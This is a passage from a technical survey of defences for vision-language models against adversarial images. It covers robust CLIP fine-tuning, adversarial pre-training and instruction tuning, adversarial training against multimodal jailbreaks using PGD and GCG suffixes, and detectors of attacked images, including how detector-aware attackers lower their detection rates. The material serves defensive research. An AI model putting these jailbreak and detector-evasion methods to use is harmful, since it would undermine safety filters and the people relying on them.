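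PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, also slightly inflates FARE-4's 32.4% average under attack. PCAM has two classes, and FARE-4 scored 50.0% on its clean images and 50.2% on attacked ones, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE-4 averages 31.0% and TeCoA-4 30.9%, so FARE's advantage under attack almost disappears. Its advantage on clean images, 61.1% against 54.2%, does not depend on PCAM.

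### How close white-box PGD comes to an adaptive test

A fine-tuned encoder's defence is entirely in its weights. The attacker has no rounding, random draw or threshold to work around, and can compute exact gradients through the deployed model. An ordinary white-box attack on that model therefore targets the defence without modification.

The search can still be too weak. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 at 4/255. An older attack took five hours and left a COCO captioning score of 55.6. Their own chain of attacks, described earlier, took 40 minutes and left a score of 21.7.

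Hossain and Imteaj report that LLaVA keeps a COCO score of 90.3 at 4/255 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 for FARE-4, about half that. For OpenFlamingo with FARE-4, Hossain and Imteaj report 56.1, almost the same as under the older attack, so their attack was probably about as strong as that one. Sim-CLIP might keep its 7-point lead under a stronger attack, but its absolute scores would fall.

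A white-box test also covers only perturbations within its budget. The three fine-tuned encoders in *ReACT-CLIP* kept between 23% and 31% at 1/255 but less than 0.5% at 8/255. Even in the lenient tests of Hossain and Imteaj, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 cut LLaVA's COCO score with FARE-4 from 83.5 to 41.6.

L-infinity training gives little assurance of robustness to adversarial patches, or to L2 perturbations that change a few hundred pixel values by far more than 4/255, because the training described here includes neither. FARE also trains the encoder to preserve the original encoder's embeddings, so instructions written legibly in a picture should keep their effect.

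Fine-tuning does help against attackers who lack the weights, since perturbations computed on the original CLIP mostly fail on a FARE encoder.

### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods keep the min-max structure but guide training with signals meant to improve on class names or raw distance. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) examined what the training attacks change. In CLIP's embedding space, clean ImageNet photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with their class sentences and 0.313 with detailed model-written captions. The table shows how far each training attack lowered these values.

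| Training attack | Similarity to class sentence | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| QT-AFT | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack mainly removes the class and leaves much of the rest of the scene, so training on it does less to protect the other content. Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, uses an attack that pushes each image away from both its caption and its original embedding. Captions that described properties as well as naming objects made the encoder more robust. Removing the nouns helped further with recognising textures, which suggests that an encoder becomes robust mainly for what the training text describes.

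TGA-ZSR, introduced in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024), trains the encoder to keep the image regions that CLIP associates with the class sentence the same before and after an attack. The paper reports a 23.84% gain in robust accuracy over FARE at 1/255. Cui and colleagues trained both on ImageNet and found TGA-ZSR a point behind FARE at that budget. At 4/255, they found TGA-ZSR almost 5 points ahead of TeCoA, but Waseda and colleagues, using AutoAttack, measured 10.3% for TGA-ZSR and 21.8% for TeCoA. This reversal could come from different training settings or from a weakness that only AutoAttack, the stronger attack, exposes.

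Cui and colleagues explain mathematically why both kinds of guidance fall short. Let Δr be the shift from the original embedding of the clean image to the new embedding of the attacked one, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Matching embeddings, as FARE does, penalises ‖Δr‖², which treats all directions alike. Matching class probabilities penalises approximately

½ Δrᵀ H Δr, with H = (1/2T²) Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)ᵀ

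where sᵢ is the embedding of class sentence i, pᵢ the probability that the original model gives it, and T the temperature. A shift matters here only if it changes the balance between two class sentences, and then in proportion to pᵢpⱼ. If the model is torn equally between two classes, that product is 0.25. If it is 99% sure of one, the product is at most about 0.01, so the penalty is some 25 times weaker and the encoder can drift.

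Their own method, TRAG, takes the important directions from the text encoder. It computes how a sentence's embedding would change if its word vectors changed slightly, and penalises image shifts most along the directions where the embedding would change most. For each image, it combines the penalties from many sentences, giving more weight to sentences that the original CLIP matches with the clean image.

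The table gives their results for ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet, averaged over 16 datasets, with the same budget for training and testing. Each cell shows clean and robust accuracy in percent. The original CLIP scores 65.6% on clean images. AGFT, another recent method, trains on the original model's softened class probabilities instead of the correct labels.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
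| TeCoA | 56.3 / 38.4 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 37.5 / 14.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.6 / 42.7 | 54.1 / 32.0 | 42.0 / 17.6 |
| FARE | 61.9 / 38.7 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 47.7 / 17.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.4 / 37.7 | 52.6 / 29.3 | 43.9 / 18.7 |
| QT-AFT | 61.0 / 39.6 | 56.1 / 29.9 | 48.0 / 18.7 |
| AGFT | 60.9 / 43.2 | 56.4 / 33.6 | 49.0 / 21.4 |
| TRAG | 63.7 / 44.4 | 59.6 / 35.1 | 54.6 / 22.2 |

TRAG has the highest average in every column, though part of its lead comes from ImageNet, the dataset used for training. At 2/255, leaving ImageNet out reduces its lead over AGFT on attacked images from 1.5 points to 1.0, and its lead over FARE on clean images from 2.5 to 1.7.

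The clearest progress is in clean accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, TRAG lowers accuracy on clean images by 11 points, while FARE lowers it by 18. Robustness has improved more slowly. After more than two years of new training objectives, TRAG is only 4.3 points more robust than FARE at that budget. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, moving from ViT-B/32 to the larger ViT-L/14 while keeping FARE's objective raised robustness by 10.5 points.

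## Adversarial training at larger scale and of the whole model

FARE and TeCoA briefly fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs. This takes little compute, but the encoder can change only a little and trains on a narrow range of pictures. To avoid these limits, some developers have since trained the encoder on attacked web images from the start, and some have also trained the language model on attacked images.

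### Pre-training CLIP on attacked images

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training at larger scale and applies it to the whole model. Its encoder, DeltaCLIP, kept 49.9% accuracy in the earlier comparison with test-time defences.

CLIP's ordinary training makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. DeltaCLIP's training does the same with attacked images. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between attacked image i and caption j, divided by the temperature. PGD perturbs the images to raise the following loss, and training updates the image encoder to lower it:

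L = −Σᵢ [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σₖ exp(s_ik) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σₖ exp(s_ki) ) ]

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption better than any other caption, and the second is small when caption i matches its own image better than any other image. TeCoA's loss resembles the first term but always uses the same 1,000 class names. Web captions describe much more than an object's class, so more of the image affects the loss.

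The images come from DataComp-1B, a public collection of web images with captions. Half the training captions are original and half are written by a model. Most of the training uses small images and short attacks to save computation.

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
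| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Training DeltaCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet, a total of only 2.56 million images, though with ten PGD steps each. If we count every patch in every pass and allow for DeltaCLIP's encoder being twice as large, DeltaCLIP took roughly 500 times as much computation as FARE, which is about as much as OpenAI needed to train the original CLIP.

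Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the encoders with two Auto-PGD attacks of 100 steps each at 4/255. DeltaCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 35.4% for FARE-4 and 42.5% for TeCoA-4. On nine other datasets, DeltaCLIP averaged 73.0% on clean images and 56.3% on attacked ones, compared with 56.6% and 23.8% for FARE-4 and 72.7% and zero for the original CLIP. The largest difference was in recognising car models, where DeltaCLIP kept 88.0% and FARE-4 12.7%. The exception was satellite images, where DeltaCLIP kept only 5.0%, less than FARE-4 and less than random guessing among ten classes would give.

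DeltaCLIP differs from FARE in model size, image size, data and training method, so these results do not show how much each difference contributes.

### Training the language model too

DeltaCLIP never learned to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, so a developer cannot simply put it into an existing LLaVA. The projection layer and language model need new training. Wang, Xie and colleagues first did this with clean images, which gave ΔLLaVA. They then trained further versions, called Δ²LLaVA, on attacked images. In this adversarial instruction tuning, PGD perturbs the image x to make the correct answer y less likely, and training makes it more likely again:

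minimise over φ: E[ max −Σₜ log p_φ(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

φ stands for the weights and q for the user's instruction. Training the 8/255 version took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, which is very little compute compared with pre-training. The developers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the language model's weights.

The table gives scores on clean images and under attack at 4/255 and 8/255, in that order. All models were tested with the chain of attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues designed. COCO scores are CIDEr, and the others are percentages.

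| Model | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 10.2 / 4.2 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 29.8 / 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 | 43.3 / 31.1 / 19.4 |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 32.4 / 22.5 |

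ΔLLaVA's apparent advantage over ordinary LLaVA on clean questions is probably due to image size. In the same paper's separate clean test, LLaVA with a CLIP encoder that accepts 336-pixel images, as ΔLLaVA's does, scores 76.6% on VQAv2, compared with 75.9% for ΔLLaVA.

Most of the added robustness comes from pre-training. Instruction tuning at 8/255 adds another 11 points on VQAv2 at that budget but lowers the score on clean images by 5 points.

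Adversarial instruction tuning fails if the encoder is not already robust. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP, the model collapsed. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) reported the same failure in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where the average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and robustness under their strongest attack stayed near zero. This is probably because an attacker can move a non-robust encoder's output almost anywhere, which leaves the language model little correct information to learn from.

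The two papers differ on whether to keep updating the encoder at this stage. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated it at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that updating a robust encoder lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they recommend freezing the encoder.

### Building on robust classifiers

A developer without the resources for adversarial pre-training can reuse an encoder that someone else has trained this way. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) uses two large image classifiers from the AdvXL project, with 632 million and about 1 billion parameters. The project trained both on attacked images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, first on billion-scale web data, with CLIP's text encoder supplying the targets, and then on ImageNet. *Robust-LLaVA* connects each classifier to the language model Vicuna-7B using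 LLaVA's ordinary training on clean images, so it needs no further adversarial training.

On COCO at 4/255, the larger model scored 76.6, compared with 35.1 for LLaVA with FARE-4. On clean images it did slightly worse than FARE-4 at captioning (110.4 against 117.3) and much worse at reading text (24.3% against 33.4%).

An LVLM with two encoders was only about as robust as the weaker one, because an attacker can use whichever encoder is easier to mislead. Adding the original CLIP to the larger classifier raised the clean COCO score to 125.9 but lowered the score under a simpler attack at 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1.

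The 2026 study by Malik, Naseer and Khan provides a fairer comparison with FARE because it includes an AdvXL encoder of the same size. This encoder went through the web-scale training stage but not the ImageNet stage. The table shows average CIDEr over two captioning sets and average accuracy over four question-answering sets, with attacks at 8/255.

| Encoder | Parameters | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
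|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 304 million | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | 304 million | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL with ImageNet stage | 632 million | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL with ImageNet stage | 1 billion | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXL, web data only | 304 million | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same with adversarial instruction tuning | 304 million | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

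The encoder trained only on web data beats one with three times as many parameters, on both clean and attacked images. Training on ImageNet classes therefore seems to remove information that an LVLM needs. A small classifier trained adversarially on ImageNet alone does worse than FARE-4 under attack.

### Training against images and text together

A user who wants a harmful answer can alter the wording of a request as well as the image. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, train against both. They first called their method ProEAT and later E2AT. It leaves the vision encoder frozen and trains the projection layer and the language model:

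1. Take a harmful request and an unrelated photograph, and use PGD at 8/255 to perturb the photograph so that compliance becomes more likely.
2. Add a suffix to the request and improve it with 20 iterations of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens to make compliance more likely.
3. Train the model to refuse the attacked pair and, at the same time, to answer ordinary questions correctly.

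The main loss has two parts:

L = −log P(refusal | x_adv, q_adv) − log P(y | x, q)

The method gives more weight to whichever part has recently been larger. The wording of the refusals also matters. Before training, LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions was 54.5%. When every training refusal used the same sentence, LLaVA began to refuse legitimate requests and its accuracy fell to 50.5%. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, its accuracy rose to 57.7%.

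On JailBreakV-28K, a fixed collection of harmful requests, E2AT lowered LLaVA's average compliance from 45.2% to 5.4%, while using a robust CLIP encoder instead lowered it only to 43.8%. E2AT also lowered compliance from 26.6% to 0.2% for Bunny and from 43.4% to 6.8% for mPLUG-Owl2.

These results are hard to interpret precisely because three tables give different compliance rates for what appears to be the same trained LLaVA, with an accuracy of 57.7% in all three. Its compliance with FigStep, an attack that puts the request into the image as text, is 18%, 7% or 4%, depending on the table. For another image attack, it is 0%, 27% or 16%.

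Most of these tests also use prompts and images that nobody optimised against the trained model. The exception may be the attacks that Lu and colleagues call adaptive. GCG's successes fell from 98 in 100 attempts on the original LLaVA to 8 on the trained one. AutoDAN, another text attack, fell from 100 to 8, and BAP, which attacks image and text together, from 68 to 2. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who is "fully aware" of the defence, but they do not state whether the attacks used the trained model's gradients or describe any change to the attacks' objectives. Their general threat model gives the attacker only API access. The results therefore do not establish robustness to an adaptive attack. A direct test would run both searches on the trained weights for far more than 20 iterations.

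VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on safe and unsafe examples, reduced compliance with FigStep attacks to zero in tests by Lu and colleagues. But *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) found that VLGuard failed against white-box attacks on either the image or the text. The paper proposes SafeMLLM, which alternates between computing adversarial noise and updating the model.

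### An attacker and a defender that train each other

PGD changes many pixels slightly. An image editor can instead add a distracting object or remove something from the background. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, train a defender, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, against edits of this kind. The attacker is an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, and both learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. Each round works as follows:

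1. The attacker edits an image that comes with a question and a correct answer.
2. A check compares the objects named in the question before and after the edit, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patches. If any object scores below 0.3, the attacker gets no reward.
3. The defender answers the question twice. The attacker earns 1 if both answers are wrong and 0.2 otherwise.
4. After training on these rewards, the attacker makes a new set of edited images. The developers keep those that the defender answers correctly in three to seven of ten attempts.
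5. The defender trains on these images and earns rewards for correct answers.

The developers first taught the attacker to add objects, but it also learned to remove and replace them and to make faint pixel changes. Keeping edits of medium difficulty helped. Training only on the hardest ones lowered the defender's score on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, by 4 points.

After three rounds, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.3% on VStar and from 64.1% to 72.4% on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images. The same reinforcement learning on unedited images reached 74.8% and 71.8%, so the edits added 5.5 points on VStar but only 0.6 on HRBench-4K. The percentages are consistent with a VStar test of 238 questions, where 5.5 points is 13 questions. VStar's developers also supplied the original training images, so some of the gain on VStar may come from familiar material.

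This defence addresses a different threat from FARE or DeltaCLIP. A localised edit can change a few pixels completely, far beyond a budget of 4/255, and a person can usually see it. It misleads the model by changing the context, such as by placing a canister near the phone that the question is about. The attacker learns only from right and wrong answers, without the defender's gradients, so it does not search for the worst pattern of small changes. None of the benchmarks contains PGD perturbations, so better scores on them are not evidence of robustness to faint noise. Training against faint noise likewise does not expose a model to localised edits.

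### What carries over to other attacks

Robustness learned at one perturbation budget extends partly to larger ones. Double Visual Defense reports that the model trained at 4/255 keeps 43.9% on VQAv2 at 8/255, while the one trained at 8/255 keeps 52.4%. For attacks that force an exact sentence, all the robust models blocked every attempt at 4/255. At 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65% of 60 attempts with FARE-4 and in 3.3% with the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255. Attacks that fail to force the sentence can still degrade the caption. For two of the six target sentences, Δ²LLaVA's captions at 16/255 scored only 42 and 52, less than half its clean score.

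Protection against harmful requests also improves, but less completely. *Robust-LLaVA* reports an attack at 128/255 meant to make models continue 1,200 toxic prompts. LLaVA gave toxic output for 503 prompts with the original CLIP, 299 with FARE-4 and 137 with the larger AdvXL classifier. These counts include any toxic output the models would have given without an attack. Against HADES, which uses harmful text and generated pictures instead of a bounded perturbation, the success rate fell only from 62% to 48%. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a robust encoder barely affected FigStep (36% to 34%), which relies on legible writing instead of a perturbation. Two of the three types of text attack became slightly more successful.

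Training on adversarial perturbations can make a model worse at handling ordinary image changes. As fog in the image went from light to heavy, LLaVA's COCO score fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 84% with FARE-4 and 57% with the larger AdvXL classifier. With JPEG compression, however, the two robust encoders lost less than CLIP did.

### Whether more scale would close the gap

Studies of image classifiers suggest that robustness improves with scale but at a declining rate. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. It fitted scaling laws and found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that gains in certified accuracy from more data eventually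 fade if the model stays the same size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted laws for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, since increasing only one wastes computation.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But its attacks are random noise, masks and image corruptions, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to computed perturbations.

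For LVLMs, the type of training has mattered much more than model size. At the same size, replacing FARE-4 with AdvXL's web-trained encoder raised the captioning score at 8/255 from 13.0 to 41.6. Doubling the size of the web-trained encoder raised it only to 44.2. The first comparison changes more than the amount of data, because AdvXL's encoder also was not constrained to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings.

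Even the best of these models lose accuracy under attack, possibly because they still need more data, computation and parameters. DeltaCLIP supports this explanation. On the nine datasets above, it matched the original CLIP on clean images and lost 17 points at 4/255, about half as many as FARE-4. Much of FARE's loss on clean images therefore seems to come from short training on narrow data. But DeltaCLIP's encoder is twice the size of CLIP's, and an ordinary encoder of that size might have scored higher on clean images, so the comparison with CLIP may understate how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training.

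The other explanation is that accuracy and robustness conflict. In the linear example at the start, many faint cues together changed the answer. A model that uses such cues is more accurate on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them, and a larger dataset does not change this. The results for Δ²LLaVA fit this explanation, since training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 made it more robust at 8/255 but lowered every clean score. DeltaCLIP's failure on satellite images also fits, since their classes often differ in fine texture.

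At large perturbation budgets, some of the gap may come from models correctly reading text that the attack has put in the image. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear in the picture as writing, which a model that can read should respond to.

The evidence suggests that scale explains much of the gap at 4/255. The evidence is weaker at 8/255, because ΔLLaVA still loses 34 points on VQAv2 and doubling the encoder's size brought only a small gain. A clearer test would be to train encoders of several sizes on the same data, with and without attacks, and check whether the difference in clean accuracy shrinks as encoder size increases.

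## Detecting attacked images from the model's internal signals

Purification, embedding correction and adversarial training are all meant to make the model answer correctly for every image, but even the best still leave it wrong on many attacked images. A detector instead computes a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The operator can then refuse the image, send it to a person or correct it, as the CLIP defences gated by noise drift do. Some detectors, such as VALD and MirrorCheck, compare several answers about an image. Others use signals from inside the model: the position of the embedding, the language model's attention, or the image's similarity to a fixed set of sentences.

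### Measuring a detector

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an image increases both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

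An AUC covers all thresholds, including many that flag too many clean images to be usable. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Position in embedding space

CLIP's image embeddings vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, found the same unevenness in other VLMs, and argue that attacks push embeddings into directions that clean images hardly use. GeoDetect compares an image's embedding z with the embeddings z₁ … zₙ of clean images, using one of four scores:

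- Nearest neighbours: the mean distance from z to its k closest clean embeddings.
- Mahalanobis distance: √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), where μ is the mean of the clean embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix.
- Kernel density: (1/n) Σⱼ K(z − zⱼ), where K is a bell-shaped function. A low density is suspicious.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID): −1 divided by the mean of log(rⱼ / r_max), where rⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and r_max the largest of these distances.

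Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to how much clean embeddings vary in that direction. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a shift of 0.05 counts as 0.5 standard deviations along the first and 5 along the second. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it, as they are when the point is far from all of them. GeoDetect computes LID at several layers of the model and combines the results with logistic regression.

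Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that attacked embeddings are farther on average from a random clean embedding than clean embeddings are, if clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some surface and attacked ones lie more than 3α from it. They justify the second condition by assuming that the attacker tries to move the embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution. An attacker who instead steers it towards the embedding of another ordinary photograph aims for a point near the surface, so the theorem may not apply.

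When attackers ignore the detector, the scores often detect attacked images almost perfectly. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and attacks at 8/255, the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUC of 99.7% on ImageNet and 100% on CIFAR-10. It did much worse on ALBEF, a VLM with an additional encoder that combines image and text. When the attack targeted that encoder's output instead of the image embedding, the AUC on ImageNet fell to 51.9%, even though the attacker was not trying to evade detection.

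Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested an attack that subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from its usual objective. The attacker knows the detection method but computes the score with different clean images from those the operator uses. The table gives the AUC in percent on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. TCL has a similar design to ALBEF.

| Model and target of the attack | Nearest neighbours, attacker ignores it | Nearest neighbours, attacker knows it | LID, attacker ignores it | LID, attacker knows it |
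|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, image embedding | 100.0 | 67.8 | 98.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, image embedding | 100.0 | 61.2 | 99.4 | 31.6 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 99.8 | 51.4 | 95.0 | 71.8 |
| ALBEF, combined embedding | 54.8 | 49.8 | 74.3 | 89.8 |
| TCL, image embedding | 96.1 | 51.3 | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| TCL, combined embedding | 32.9 | 50.6 | 84.7 | 91.8 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call GeoDetect robust in this test, but that is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score, which is close to guessing on ALBEF and TCL. LID's AUC of 31.6% on CLIP ViT-B/16 means it usually rates attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. LID did better on COCO, with an AUC between 84% and 95%.

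Even these figures may be too high. For attacks on the combined embedding, LID did better against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one, which suggests that the informed attacker's search was weak. The two tests used different numbers of clean reference images, which may explain part of the difference, but the search probably still fell well short of the worst case.

### Attention during an irrelevant question

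Embedding scores need only an encoder, but *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also uses the LVLM's language model. The operator runs the LVLM on the image with a question unrelated to the user's request, such as "Is there a clock?" The operator ignores the answer and uses the attention that the language model assigns to each image token when it generates the first word.

InstructBLIP represents an image as 32 tokens, and the language model in the version tested has 32 layers. Taking the highest attention value for each token in each layer gives 1,024 numbers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that, for yes-or-no questions, these numbers form a regular pattern when the image is clean, and that attacks disturb it. They trained a linear classifier on the patterns of 5,000 clean images and the same images attacked at 8/255. A decision tree using just two of the 1,024 numbers classified 87.6%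 of images correctly.

On new COCO photographs, with the same attack, PIP caught 96.5% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. It wrongly flagged 10% of clean ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues also report a 10% false-positive rate on COCO when the attack targets the vision encoder, and attribute it to the change of attack. But the attack cannot change how a fixed classifier labels clean images. A copying error seems more likely, because all the figures for that test match those for ImageNet.

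The paper proposes asking three questions to reduce false alarms. On ImageNet, raising an alarm only when all three indicated an attack lowered the false-positive rate from 10% to about 5.7%. On COCO, requiring two of the three gave a rate of about 1.2%, no better than the 1% from a single question in most of the paper's COCO tests.

PIP detects far fewer attacked images when the perturbation is smaller. It detected 83% of them at 4/255 but 38% at 2/255, and strong attacks still defeat undefended LVLMs at 2/255. Some of the missed images may not have fooled InstructBLIP, and missing those would do no harm. Still, an attacker with a good search method could probably often evade PIP just by using a smaller perturbation.

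Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack that includes the attention pattern in its optimisation. Such an attack should be straightforward, because attention weights are differentiable functions of the pixels and the classifier is linear. Even if the operator kept the question secret, the attacker could optimise over many questions at once, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over random alterations.

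### Similarity to a fixed set of prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, return to CLIP-style models. Their detector, from October 2026, compares the image with a fixed set of general sentences, separate from the class names that CLIP is choosing among. An attack may produce a confident and plausible prediction while distorting the image's similarity to many unrelated sentences. The detector works as follows:

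1. Compute the image's cosine similarity to each of 70 prompts, giving a list s. The prompts cover seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.
2. Rescale the list to length 1. For each category, take the sum of the positive similarities, the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum. This gives 28 features.
3. Divide the seven positive sums by their total to get each category's share. Compute the entropy of these shares, which is high when they are nearly equal, and the gap between the two largest. This adds 2 features.
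4. Link each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings, and measure how much the image's similarity differs between linked prompts. This adds 8 features.
5. For the two categories with the largest shares, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from the pattern typical of clean images. This adds 2 features.
6. Make three slightly altered copies of the image, using small shifts, mild blur or contrast changes. Measure how much the embedding and the list s change on average. This adds 2 features.
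7. Add the length of the image embedding, which brings the total to 43.
8. Standardise the features using clean images, and pass them to a small neural network with three hidden layers, which outputs the score.

The main feature in step 4 is E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs, where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. If "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf" were linked prompts, a clean image should be about equally similar to both, and a large difference would raise E. Four features describe such differences around individual prompts. The other three describe how the pattern of similarities changes when each one moves partway towards the average of its neighbours. The length in step 7, as the paper defines it, adds no information because the embedding has already been scaled to length 1.

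Only the small network needs to be trained, using clean and attacked images. In the standard test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each attack. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on CIFAR-10, the PGD detector had an AUC of 98.9%. Detectors trained only on PGD images also detected four other attacks, with AUCs between 90% and 99.8% across three datasets and three encoders.

With only the 30 features from steps 2 and 3, the detector caught 74.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the altered copies raised this to 88.3%, and using all 43 features raised it to 92.85%. The copies also account for most of the running time. The full detector took 29 milliseconds per image on an A100 GPU, compared with 13 without the copies and 6 for GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour score.

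Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a detector that uses only CLIP's highest class probability, which was enough on some data. With ViT-B/16 on Tiny ImageNet, it beat the full method on four of five attacks, including PGD (99.4% against 98.2%). On STL-10, however, it reached only 67.4% under PGD, compared with 98.0% for the full method.

A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 used attacks that took each detector into account. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the response-profile detector's AUC was 82.4%, while the best of the four geometric scores, Mahalanobis distance, reached 74.1%. Under an attack that warps the image instead of recolouring it, the figures were 76.9% and 65.1%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that the attacks included "detector-aware optimization", but do not give the loss function, the weight on evading the detector, or the share of evasive images that still fooled CLIP. The lead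 over the geometric scores is encouraging, but without these details we cannot judge how close 82.4% is to the worst case.

If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 82.4% would catch only about 37% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%. The same calculation gives 93% for the full 43-feature detector, which has an AUC of 98.7%. Its measured rate is 92.85%, so the approximation seems reasonable here.

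### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most published tests use equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but in most services attacks are presumably rare. Let π be the share of images that are attacked. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(attacked | alarm) = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take the response-profile detector at its best measured setting, with 92.85% detection and 5% false alarms, and suppose that 100 of a million images are attacked. The detector catches about 93 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 540 is genuine. If the attackers know the detector and it catches 37%, there are 37 hits and just as many false alarms.

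Axelsson (1999) made this argument about detecting computer intrusions, and concluded that the false-positive rate may need to be about 1 in 100,000. In the example above, that rate would produce only 10 false alarms, and about 90% of alarms would be genuine. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 clean images, even if none of them caused a false alarm, and PIP's main tests used 1,000.

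The same detector may be useful where attacks are common. If one image in ten is attacked, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. The harm from false alarms also depends on the response. Refusing 50,000 clean images would annoy many users, whereas mildly correcting them might change few answers.

### How attackers evade detectors

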